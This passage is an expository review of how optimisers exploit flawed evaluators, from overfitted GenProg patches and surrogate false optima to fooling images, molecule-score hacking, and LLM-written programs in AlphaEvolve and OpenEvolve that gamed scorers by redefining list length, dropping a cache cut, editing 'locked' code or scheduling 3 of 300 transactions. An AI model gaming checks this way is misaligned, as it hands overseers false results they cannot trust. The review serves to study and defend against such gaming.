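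Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, asked how many passing patches exist. They defined 16 versions of the search space for each of the 69 real bugs in GenProg's benchmark and counted the patches the two systems found in up to 12 hours per run. For 45 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, none contained more than one correct patch.

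Wrong patches that passed every test were far more common than correct ones. Outside PHP, the search spaces typically held hundreds of plausible patches for each correct one, and sometimes up to a thousand. In its standard configuration, SPR found 2,558 plausible patches for the non-PHP programs, of which 8 were correct, or about 1 in 320. These figures cover only bugs for which at least one search space contained a correct patch. For the other 45 bugs, any plausible patch would have been wrong.

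PHP shows how much a better test suite can help. It has 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark, and SPR's ratio there was 15 correct patches out of 197, about 1 in 13. For three PHP bugs, every plausible patch was correct. This is not a controlled comparison, since PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests, but Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the test suite.

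A richer search space can also lead to fewer correct repairs. Prophet's standard space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass the tests was correct. The largest space contained correct patches for 24 bugs, but the first patch to pass was correct for only 6. For 11 others, a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining 7, Prophet ran out of time before it found any patch that passed.

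In those 11 cases, the search found an exploit before the intended solution. Allowing new kinds of edits makes some correct patches possible, but it can also add far more incorrect patches that pass the tests. In the standard search space, 11 of SPR's first patches were correct. Prophet did better because it used information outside the tests.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with held-out tests. They ran GenProg and a similar tool on small programs written by students, giving the tools one set of tests and judging the repairs with a second, independent set. The tools were unlikely to increase the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most of its tests, they were as likely to break one as to fix one. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches. The novice programmers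 also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

### The replies of GenProg's authors

GenProg's developers acknowledged the problem publicly. In his 2013 talk, Weimer said that a repair can only be as good as the worse of the repair method and the test suite. For any test, he suggested asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Le Goues also co-wrote the study of overfitting by Smith and colleagues.

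In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues agree that tests are always incomplete, so some wrong program will always pass them. They see GenProg mainly as proof that a machine could produce useful patches for real programs. But they think the usual standard for a correct patch, a match with the developers' repair, is probably too strict. For example, GenProg once closed a security hole in a program called openldap by deleting a faulty loop. Unlike the developers' repair, this limited certain numeric tags to 127. Openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behaved identically in practice.

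This is a good argument against requiring a patch to match the developers' version exactly, but it doesn't justify accepting the patches that Qi and colleagues rejected, because they had a test that each of those patches failed.

Le Goues and colleagues also argue that losing a feature can be acceptable. In one experiment, a web server had a security hole in a PHP function. A GenProg patch might close the hole but also stop the function from replacing single characters. When the team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. Losing the feature may well be acceptable if an attack is under way and no programmer is available. But past requests are also an incomplete test suite, because they can't show how the patch affects requests that nobody has sent yet.

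### How far the gap has narrowed

Later systems did better on the original benchmark of 105 bugs. According to the slides from Qi and colleagues, SPR produced plausible patches for 41 bugs and correct ones for 11, while Prophet produced plausible patches for 42 and correct ones for 15. GenProg correctly repaired 11% of the bugs it plausibly patched, compared with 36% for Prophet.

This comparison is hard to extend to the present because researchers now use different collections of bugs and different definitions of "correct". They commonly run patches on held-out tests, automatically generated tests and random inputs, and compare them with the developers' repair. Companies such as Facebook have deployed repair systems. Le Goues and colleagues report that tests are still the standard guide in the field, including for patches written by language models.

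How much harm a wrong patch does depends on who receives it. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which programmers were far more likely to fix a bug when given correct suggestions than when given only tests. Overfitted suggestions made them less likely to fix it, but by a smaller amount. Only one in nine of GenProg's repairs was correct, so a programmer would see about eight bad suggestions for every good one. For the suggestions to help overall, a good one would have to raise the chance of a fix by more than eight times as much as a bad one lowers it. At Prophet's rate, it would only have to raise it by about twice as much.

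## What happens when the score comes from a learned model?

A program-repair system can test every candidate, because running a test suite is fairly quick. In other design problems, scoring a single candidate takes a laboratory experiment or a long simulation. Designers then often train a fast model on the measurements they already have and use it to predict the rest. This model, called a surrogate, becomes part of the evaluator, so selection favours any candidate that it overrates.

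Surrogates can save a great deal of computing time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) mentions three-dimensional airflow simulations that each took over ten hours on a high-performance computer. At ten hours each, the 200,000 evaluations in one run of the gopher-trap study would take about 228 years. Designers also use surrogates when the score depends on human taste, as in art or music, because people get tired of judging.

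### A curve with its peak in the wrong place

Suppose a designer wants to know the angle at which a small wing produces the most lift. She has time for three wind-tunnel tests, and measures 2 newtons at 0 degrees, 9 at 4 degrees and 14 at 8 degrees. She then fits a curve through the three points:

predicted lift = 2 + 2x − x²/16,

where x is the angle in degrees. A genetic algorithm searches for the best angle on this curve and returns 16 degrees, with a predicted lift of 18 newtons.

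Suppose the curve is correct up to 12 degrees. Beyond that, the air stops following the top of the wing and the wing stalls, so the real lift at 16 degrees is only 8 newtons. The designer would have done better to keep the 8-degree setting she had already tested.

The curve fits all three of her measurements perfectly, so checking it against them would not have revealed the problem. Her tests stopped at 8 degrees, but the predicted lift kept rising beyond that, so selection moved the population to untested angles. Like a simulator, a surrogate can also be too pessimistic, and then the search passes over good designs.

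More inputs make this worse. Jin notes that a quadratic curve with n inputs has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, and fitting it takes at least that many measurements. The wing has one input, so it needs three measurements. The six-legged robot's gait had 36 settings, so it would need 703, and even then the fit could be badly wrong for gaits that weren't measured.

### False optima and re-measurement

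Jin calls a result like the 16-degree wing a false optimum, meaning an optimum of the approximate model that is not an optimum of the original fitness function. He considers this very likely if a search uses only the approximate model. But researchers very often assumed that their model was accurate and never went back to the original function.

The standard remedy is to keep measuring some candidates directly during the run and to refit the surrogate with the results. If the designer tests the 16-degree wing, she gets 8 newtons. Refitting the curve to all four measurements by least squares moves its peak to about 9.5 degrees. The new curve fits the first three measurements less well than the old one did. It predicts 13.8 newtons at its peak, and the real wing produces 15.4, more than in any of her earlier tests.

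Jin describes several ways to choose which candidates to measure. The designer can measure the candidate that the surrogate rates highest in each generation, a random selection of candidates, or every candidate in an occasional generation. Measuring the top candidate can help catch a false optimum, since a false optimum will be among the highest-rated candidates. A fixed schedule can make the search swing back and forth if the surrogate has large errors, so some methods measure more often when the surrogate has been inaccurate.

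A more cautious option is to use the surrogate only to help choose the first population and to guide crossover and mutation. Those steps are otherwise random, so even a poor model will usually improve on chance. The real fitness function still determines which candidates survive. However, this approach may not save many measurements.

Recent systems combine these ideas. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) uses the original function to decide when to move from one surrogate to the next. It warns that false optima are a more serious problem in data with many dimensions. In *Deep learning-guided evolutionary optimization for protein design* (2026), a genetic algorithm generates protein sequences and a surrogate selects which ones to evaluate. The paper claims an advantage only if evaluation takes more resources than training the surrogate and generating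 sequences, and if the surrogate is reasonably accurate.

Re-measuring makes the surrogate match the original function more closely, but it can't correct for anything that function leaves out. If the designer cares about drag as well as lift, more lift tests won't make the surrogate account for drag.

### Images that look like nothing

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a label to a picture and a confidence to that label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites with one cell per label and used a classifier's confidence as the fitness function.

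The experiments used two image classifiers, one trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and the other on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They also used two kinds of genome. One listed the value of every pixel. The other described a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

| Classifier | Genome | Generations | Median confidence |
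|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the images looked like television static or abstract wallpaper. The classifier's median confidence of 88% was about as high as its confidence on real photographs. Even the pixel genome, which did badly overall with the photograph classifier, produced images for 45 categories that the classifier labeled with at least 99% confidence.

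Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, so these images are exploits by their own prior standard. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred such pictures from the same kind of pattern genome by choosing the ones they liked. So unlike GenProg, which often could not express a correct repair, this search could have produced recognisable pictures, but selection by the classifier's score favoured other images.

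Nguyen and colleagues think the reason is that a classifier can tell baseballs from the other categories by learning only features that baseballs have and the others lack. The evolved "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated a feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The classifier estimates how likely each label is for a given image, but not how likely such an image is to occur. It has no "none of these" label and divides the whole space of possible images among the labels it has, though real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space.

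Nguyen and colleagues tried adding that label by giving the digit classifier an eleventh category for fooling images. They retrained it and ran the search again, but new fooling images still scored 99.99%. They repeated this for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, with no improvement.

Retraining worked much better on photographs, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier may have learned to detect the style of images the pattern genome produces more than their lack of content. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it classified 45 as fooling images. A search that relied on this classifier would reject many of the images its designer wanted.

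The effect also occurs without evolution. Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score, to produce mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

### Molecules that score well and are no use

Drug designers face the same problem when they search for molecules that will act on a chosen protein. Laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to guide every step, so designers rely on computed scores, which can fail for two reasons.

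Some scores come from a formula, such as the docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a run that optimised only this score, which it calls "highly exploitable". The best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy. Greasy molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so they make bad drugs. This was a single run, intended only as an illustration. The failure resembles the 23-metre lens more than the fooling images, because the score left out requirements that a chemist would have listed, such as solubility.

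Other scores come from a model trained on molecules that chemists have already tested. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, designed an experiment to test whether searches exploit the quirks of such a model. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe and repeat the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

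The experiment splits a set of tested molecules in half. One model, trained on the first half, guides the search. One control model is trained on the same half with a different random seed, and another is trained on the second half. All three are random forests, which consist of many simple decision trees, and a molecule's score is the share of trees that classify it as active. A molecule that scores highly because of real chemistry should do so on all three models, while one that scores highly because of a quirk in the guiding model should score lower on the controls.

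Renz and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm and two other search methods on three protein targets. The guiding model's score rose throughout the search, while the control scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell. They concluded that the searches were exploiting biases in the guiding model or its data, and suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. This requires setting aside much of the data for a control model, which is a drawback when each target has only 667 to 842 molecules.

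Langevin and colleagues dispute the cause. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and found that the models disagreed about these even without any search. For one target, the held-out molecules that the guiding model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the control model trained on the other half. Simply picking the top scorers from a list would have produced a similar gap.

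Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the models agreed beforehand, and started each search from the held-out molecules. The gap almost disappeared. They therefore attribute the original gap to weak models trained on small, noisy datasets rather than to the search methods.

Their evidence weakens the claim that search itself makes a good predictor unreliable. But a weak predictor is still a problem, because the optimizer's curse still applies and a search can pick from far more candidates than any list contains. Their fix changed both the models and the starting molecules, so it doesn't show how much each change helped. Starting near the tested molecules may have kept the search where the predictions were reliable.

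Langevin and colleagues also concede that molecules could still be poor when the models agreed on them. On the repaired tasks, one of the other search methods, a neural network that writes molecules as text, still produced structures that no drug chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. All three scores predicted the same property, and none measured whether a chemist could make the molecule or it would be stable.

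Comparing predictions with independent calculations gives more direct evidence that the predictions get worse on new designs. *Deep learning workflow for the inverse design of molecules* describes a search for molecules with a small energy gap, a property that affects how they interact with light. The surrogate's average error was 0.11 electronvolts on the original molecules and 0.45 on newly generated ones. The smallest gap in the original data was 0.98 electronvolts and the search reached 0.75, so the average error on new molecules was about twice the improvement.

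### When the judge of the methods is also a model

Researchers who compare search methods often use learned models too, because they can't test every method's proteins in a laboratory. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the ranking of 12 methods depended on the scoring model. One task was to design brighter versions of a fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. The training examples differed from the natural protein by at most 15 changes.

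Surana and colleagues trained the same scoring model five times, changing only the random seed. Across the five versions, three different methods took first place on the protein task. On a second task, with short DNA sequences, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES came second with one seed and eighth with another. Changing the type of scoring model affected the rankings more. The two methods that ranked first and second on the protein task under one model came tenth and last under two other models.

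One method, BootGen, came first on the DNA task every time. Surana and colleagues attribute this to BootGen exploiting the models' unreliability on sequences unlike their training data. If they are right, all five models were unreliable in similar ways, and changing the random seed did not fix the problem.

### Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties help?

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If its members disagree about a candidate, at least some of them must be wrong, so the designer can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the score. *Trustworthy Inverse Molecular Design via Alignment with Molecular Dynamics* measures disagreement by the variance of the predictions,

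U = average of the squared predictions − square of the average prediction,

which is zero if all the models agree.

The wing's designer could fit both a straight line and the curve to her first three measurements. At 8 degrees the line predicts 14.3 newtons and the curve predicts 14. At 16 degrees they predict 26.3 and 18, which are both much too high, but the gap between them gives her some warning. Suppose she scores each angle by the average prediction minus k times the square root of U. For two models, the square root of U is half the gap between their predictions. With k = 1, the search still returns 16 degrees. With k = 2 it returns 12 degrees, which happens to be the real wing's best angle, and with k = 3 it returns 10 degrees, which is safe but slightly weaker. She can't know which k is right without testing more wings.

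Nguyen and colleagues tried an ensemble on the photograph task, scoring images by the average confidence of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories. The median confidence was 65.2%, so the ensemble made fooling images harder to find but did not prevent them.

Separately trained networks share some errors. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one photograph classifier, then tested them on another that differed only in its random starting values. The second classifier gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first, though both were at least 99% confident about only 6%. An ensemble can block an exploit that works on one member, but it can't detect a mistake that all its members make.

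Recent work on molecules reports clearer gains. Most of it uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but the predictors are similar and the searches push towards high scores in the same way. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, compared making low uncertainty part of the score with making the generator learn less from molecules with uncertain predictions. They report that the share of apparent hits that were true hits rose from 0.5 to 0.75, and that the number of true hits nearly doubled. In one of their three test settings, they made the error grow with distance from the training data, which is the ideal case for this method. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) also credits uncertainty-scaled rewards with keeping the generator from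 overfitting to spurious high scores.

Simpler restrictions can also work. *PairIT* (2026) describes a generator that starts from a known molecule and tries to improve it. Without a penalty for straying too far from that molecule, the generator ended up producing molecules that exploited errors in the property model and bore almost no resemblance to the original. Adding a penalty restored the resemblance and kept predicted activity high, as did rejecting any molecule below a fixed similarity to the original.

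In *OLEDLM* (2026), which designs molecules for displays, the predictor gave favourable scores to some generated text that did not describe a possible molecule. A penalty for invalid text raised the share of valid outputs from 88.5% to 97.4% without making the predicted properties less accurate.

These restrictions also limit what a search can discover, since a better molecule may well be unlike the known ones. The problem is worse with several predictors, because each is reliable for a different set of molecules, and those sets may barely overlap. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* adjusts how strict the restriction is for each predictor. Its search produced promising molecules, including some known drug-like inhibitors.

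Whether to penalise uncertainty depends on whether the designer can still take measurements. If she can, an uncertain candidate may be the most useful one to test, and many surrogate methods give such candidates a bonus. In the wing example, the designer learned more from testing at 16 degrees than she would have from testing again at 6. If she had to build whatever the search returned, the same bonus would steer the search towards angles where the wing stalls.

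### Scoring models that read text

Language models can score candidates that no formula could, such as programming puzzles or conversations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes that follows up the one by Lehman and colleagues, describes two evolutionary searches that had problems with such scorers.

ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, generates Python puzzles. One language model writes each puzzle and its solution, and a program checks that the code works. Another language model then labels which of ten listed skills are needed to solve the puzzle. The system uses a version of MAP-Elites with a cell for each combination of skills, and it aims to fill as many cells as possible.

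In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began adding a comment at the top of its code that listed skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal. The code was actually simple and did not involve those skills, but the labelling model repeated what was in the comment. Most of the cells filled up, and the archive appeared to contain a wide variety of difficult puzzles.

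This requires no intention to deceive, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as lying. The generator's instructions named the target skills, so it was likely to mention them in its comments, and the archive kept puzzles whose labels filled empty cells. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments. Misleading function names could presumably have a similar effect, though the account mentions no such case.

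In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues used MAP-Elites to help developers find weaknesses in a language model's safety training in advance. The search varied prompts and kept those that appeared to draw unsafe responses. A prompt's fitness was the probability, as estimated by a separate classifier, that the response was unsafe.

The search found some real weaknesses, but it also found prompts that led the classifier to label harmless responses as unsafe. These filled the archive with useless entries. Samvelyan attributes this to the prompts becoming so unlike ordinary text that they fell outside the range of both the target model's and the classifier's training. The search was supposed to find inputs that made the target model fail, but the score rose just as readily when the classifier failed.

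The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares responses instead of giving each one a score, and Samvelyan reports that the judge was more resistant to the problem. He gives no error rates for either, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

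## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

In ACES, one language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled them. Researchers now use language models in the same way to search for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. A random change usually damages a program, but a language model usually returns code that runs and is relevant to the problem. The model's input also includes a description of the task, which gives it some information about what the designer wants, but the fitness function still determines which programs survive.

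### How the loop works

The best-known systems are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve, an open-source engine similar to AlphaEvolve. An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that returns scores (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*).

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of OpenEvolve. OpenEvolve picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs and puts its full code into a prompt with three to five other programs that scored well or look unusual. The language model replies with an edit, and OpenEvolve applies it, then runs and scores the new program. The archive is a MAP-Elites grid sorted by code length and by how much the code differs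 from other code. OpenEvolve keeps several such archives, called islands, and copies some programs from one to the next every few generations.

FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines and uses millions of model outputs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of outputs.

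They mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where each candidate is itself a search program. For the hiker, AlphaEvolve would evolve a program that looks for good bags, instead of evolving the bag itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to tests of millions of objects. This saves money, but a run with a few thousand programs may put billions of objects through the scoring function, and any of them could trigger a flaw in it.

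### Edits that random mutation would not make

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on classical inequalities for which mathematicians already know the best functions. For one, the answer is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed it immediately or after one or two rounds. An ordinary numerical search would have approximated the curve point by point. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the speed to the language model, which could recognise the formula and recall the known result.

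The same knowledge of mathematics and code can produce exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for that type.

A Python program can define its own kind of list and choose what length the list reports. The mathematician did not say which problem was involved, but suppose the task is to fit as many discs as possible into a square without overlaps, and the score is the length of the list of discs. A candidate could return three discs in a list that always reports a length of 1,000. The evaluator would check the three real discs, find no overlap and award 1,000 points. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but this trick would still work because the evaluator runs the candidate's own definition of length.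 The designer can prevent it by copying the items one by one into an ordinary list before counting them.

A minimal version of this trick takes about 40 characters of Python. There are about 10^79 strings of 40 printable characters, so a search that changed characters at random would almost certainly never write it. Genetic programming uses larger building blocks, but somebody has to supply them. GenProg could only delete, copy or move statements that the program already contained. A language model can write any code, so it can reach many more good solutions and many more exploits. Prophet had a similar problem when its designers allowed new kinds of edit, because the number of wrong patches that passed the tests grew faster than the number of correct ones.

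An exploit written as code is easier to understand than Thompson's circuit, but only if someone reads it. AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs in a run, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians in the study mostly judged progress from the score chart, pictures of the constructions, and summaries another model wrote.

Google DeepMind also gave them a critique agent, a language model that checks the problem description, the starting program and the evaluator for known loopholes before the run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues call it effective at identifying common exploits, but report that new ones still often appeared during runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The agent doesn't check the candidates that the search later produces, and its prompt lists only patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had seen during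 development.

The study gives no counts of exploits with and without the agent, and Bäuerle and colleagues concede they have limited evidence that their tools work. Their report that exploits persisted is more convincing, because they all work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve and had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Mathematics should suit this kind of search, because a computer can often check an answer exactly. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and improved on the best known result in several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the verifier (their name for the evaluator).

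It appeared in the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was

smallest value of ∫ f(x)·f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had proved that no function can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a very irregular function with a score above that limit.

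Georgiev and colleagues don't describe these functions, but one could work as follows. Suppose the verifier estimates the integral in the denominator by averaging f at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 almost everywhere, with a narrow dip to 0.1 at each of those points, has a true average of nearly 1 and an estimated average of 0.1. The score is divided by the square of the estimate, so it is about 100 times too high even if the verifier gets everything else right.

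If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues write, they would allow only step functions with a limited height and steps of fixed width. A step function is constant across each step, so a computer can work out its area exactly, and the function can't hide anything between the sample points. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the known bounds. On one of them, where the best constant can't exceed 1, they raised the lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961. (Another team had reached 0.9016 in the meantime.)

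Rounding is another source of false scores. Most programs store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about 16 digits. With this rounding, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, so a program can get the sign of a very small quantity wrong. In one of the 67 problems, the score depended on the last place where a function changes sign. A verifier that missed a late sign change would make the function look better than it was. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. In a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits.

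Georgiev and colleagues sometimes accepted a small error and dealt with it afterwards. One task was to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere so that they all touch it without overlapping. Floating-point arithmetic often can't produce an overlap of exactly zero, so the verifier accepted total overlaps below about 10^−20. They then corrected for this error in the fitness function with a mathematical argument that an exact arrangement must exist close to the approximate one. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

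Another AlphaEvolve user rebuilt his evaluator while he was using it. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, worked on a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each card in a deck shows the graph with one point and its lines deleted, and there is one card for each point. The puzzle is to work out the original graph from the full deck. The cards must not show which point is which. If every card kept the same numbering, a program could overlay the cards and copy the lines, which would earn a perfect score without solving the puzzle.

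Bérczi therefore renumbered the points on every card at random. He tested each candidate on five renumberings of the same deck and kept the worst score. The evaluator also stored the decks that candidates had failed on and reused them in later rounds.

His early evaluator also compared graphs with a fast method that could be fooled. The method gives each graph a code based on how many neighbours each point has, how many neighbours those have, and so on. Identical graphs always get the same code, but some different graphs do too. For example, a ring of six points and two separate triangles get the same code because every point in both has two neighbours. A candidate could therefore score well with a graph that had the right code but the wrong shape. Bérczi replaced the codes with an exact comparison, which takes longer.

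After these changes, AlphaEvolve produced programs that solved all 1,420 test cases for one family of graphs and all 896 for another. These results don't prove that the programs work on every graph in those families, and Bérczi states the general claims only as conjectures.

### A policy that kept everything

Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models use. When a model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of a word, in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to keep, and a good one discards most of the cache while the model still answers questions about the prompt correctly.

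Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 rounds each. When they tested the best policies with instructions to discard 88% of the cache, two of the policies scored 95.6 on a set of long-text tasks, while the same model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. They thought this was suspiciously close, so they looked at which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them.

The original program ranked the tokens so that the best k came last, then cut the list down to those k and returned them. The language model's edit removed the cut, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator used during the search checked the answers but not the number of tokens, and a policy that discards nothing gives very good answers. Once Poudel and colleagues restored the cut, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The policy they eventually published scored 84.6.

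The missing piece of code was only five characters long, so random mutation could also have removed it. There are about 20,000 ways to delete one to ten consecutive characters from a 2,000-character program, and one of them removes exactly this piece. A few neighbouring deletions would also have let the program keep too many tokens. The language model made the change in two out of four runs, or about once per 700 edits if every edit was equally likely to make it. Four runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is consistent with a language model needing fewer attempts than random mutation.

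The same four runs never found the kind of policy Poudel and colleagues were looking for. The program's documentation listed the measurements the published policy relies on, but none of the best programs used them. The model could produce the exploit by omitting one small operation, but the real improvement required replacing the whole basis of the scoring.

In a later and longer run, Poudel and colleagues tried to rule out such edits by marking the scoring formula as the only part that should change. This left the code that selects tokens outside the editable region. By round 1,073, the search had produced a policy that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache, close to the published policy's 91.2. The search did not keep this policy. At round 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, but the step that discards part of the cache was again missing, this time from the selection code that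 was supposed to be locked.

The markers were only comments, and OpenEvolve applied edits both inside and outside them. The evaluator for this run still did not check how many tokens a policy returned. Poudel and colleagues now treat a policy as invalid, instead of giving it a low score, if it returns the wrong number of tokens, repeats a token or names one that doesn't exist.

Both exploits were fairly easy to notice, because a compressed cache should not do as well as a full one. A policy that kept 30% of the tokens when it was supposed to keep 12% would also have had an unfair advantage, but its score might have looked like a real advance.

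### Three transactions out of 300

These cases don't show how often exploits occur or how much they distort published results. The best figures so far come from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). The team, at IBM Research, analysed logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its strategy during the run. In each run, gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed 200 programs, for a total of about 120,000.

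For comparison, Oved and colleagues also used independent sampling, in which the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, without seeing earlier attempts. If evolution is worth the extra effort, its best program should clearly beat the best independent sample.

One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that the system would process them as fast as possible. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best from independent sampling, but its schedule contained only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer did not check that the other 297 were there, and a schedule with three transactions presumably finishes very quickly.

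Oved and colleagues then audited both sides under the same rule. They went through each run in order, re-ran any program that would have become the new best, and counted it only if it scheduled all 300 transactions. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02, because the audit replaced a program that had looked five times as good with one that was 2% better. OpenEvolve's advantage fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the best program from each of its 40 runs scheduled every transaction.

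Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program. A researcher who did a single run would therefore probably never have seen one. But researchers often do many runs and report the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, the chance that at least one of 40 does is

1 − 0.975^40 = 64%.

The exploit outscores every honest program, so it becomes the reported result whenever it appears.

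Looking at the runners-up would not always have helped. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit in different code, and more than a third of all the candidates had the exploit's score. Once one program used the exploit, the search chose that program as a parent and the language model wrote variations on it. The exploit in the earlier example took over the population in much the same way.

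The audit also found flaws in the scorers for two other tasks, Cloudcast and PRISM. In Cloudcast, a program plans how to send data to several destinations at the lowest cost. In PRISM, it schedules requests to language models. The remaining two tasks were geometry problems. One was to pack circles into a square. The other, the Heilbronn problem, was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

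| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's advantage fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
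| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a check had already excluded it |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | – |

The false prices in Cloudcast were the hardest to catch. The scorer calculated the cost from network data that the candidate had submitted, instead of from the network it had given the candidate. A plan could therefore deliver all the data, pass every check on delivery and still be scored at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

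The number of exploits depended heavily on the scorer. The same model and three methods produced 22 runs with a degenerate winner on PRISM and none on the geometry problems, whose evaluators check the candidate's output themselves. For example, the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the permitted area.

Oved and colleagues also corrected for unequal token use. A prompt for evolution contains earlier programs, so one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. After the audit and with equal token budgets, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Equal budgets alone would not have exposed the false schedule. Its advantage stayed at 5.06 because AdaEvolve had found it early in the run, using few tokens.

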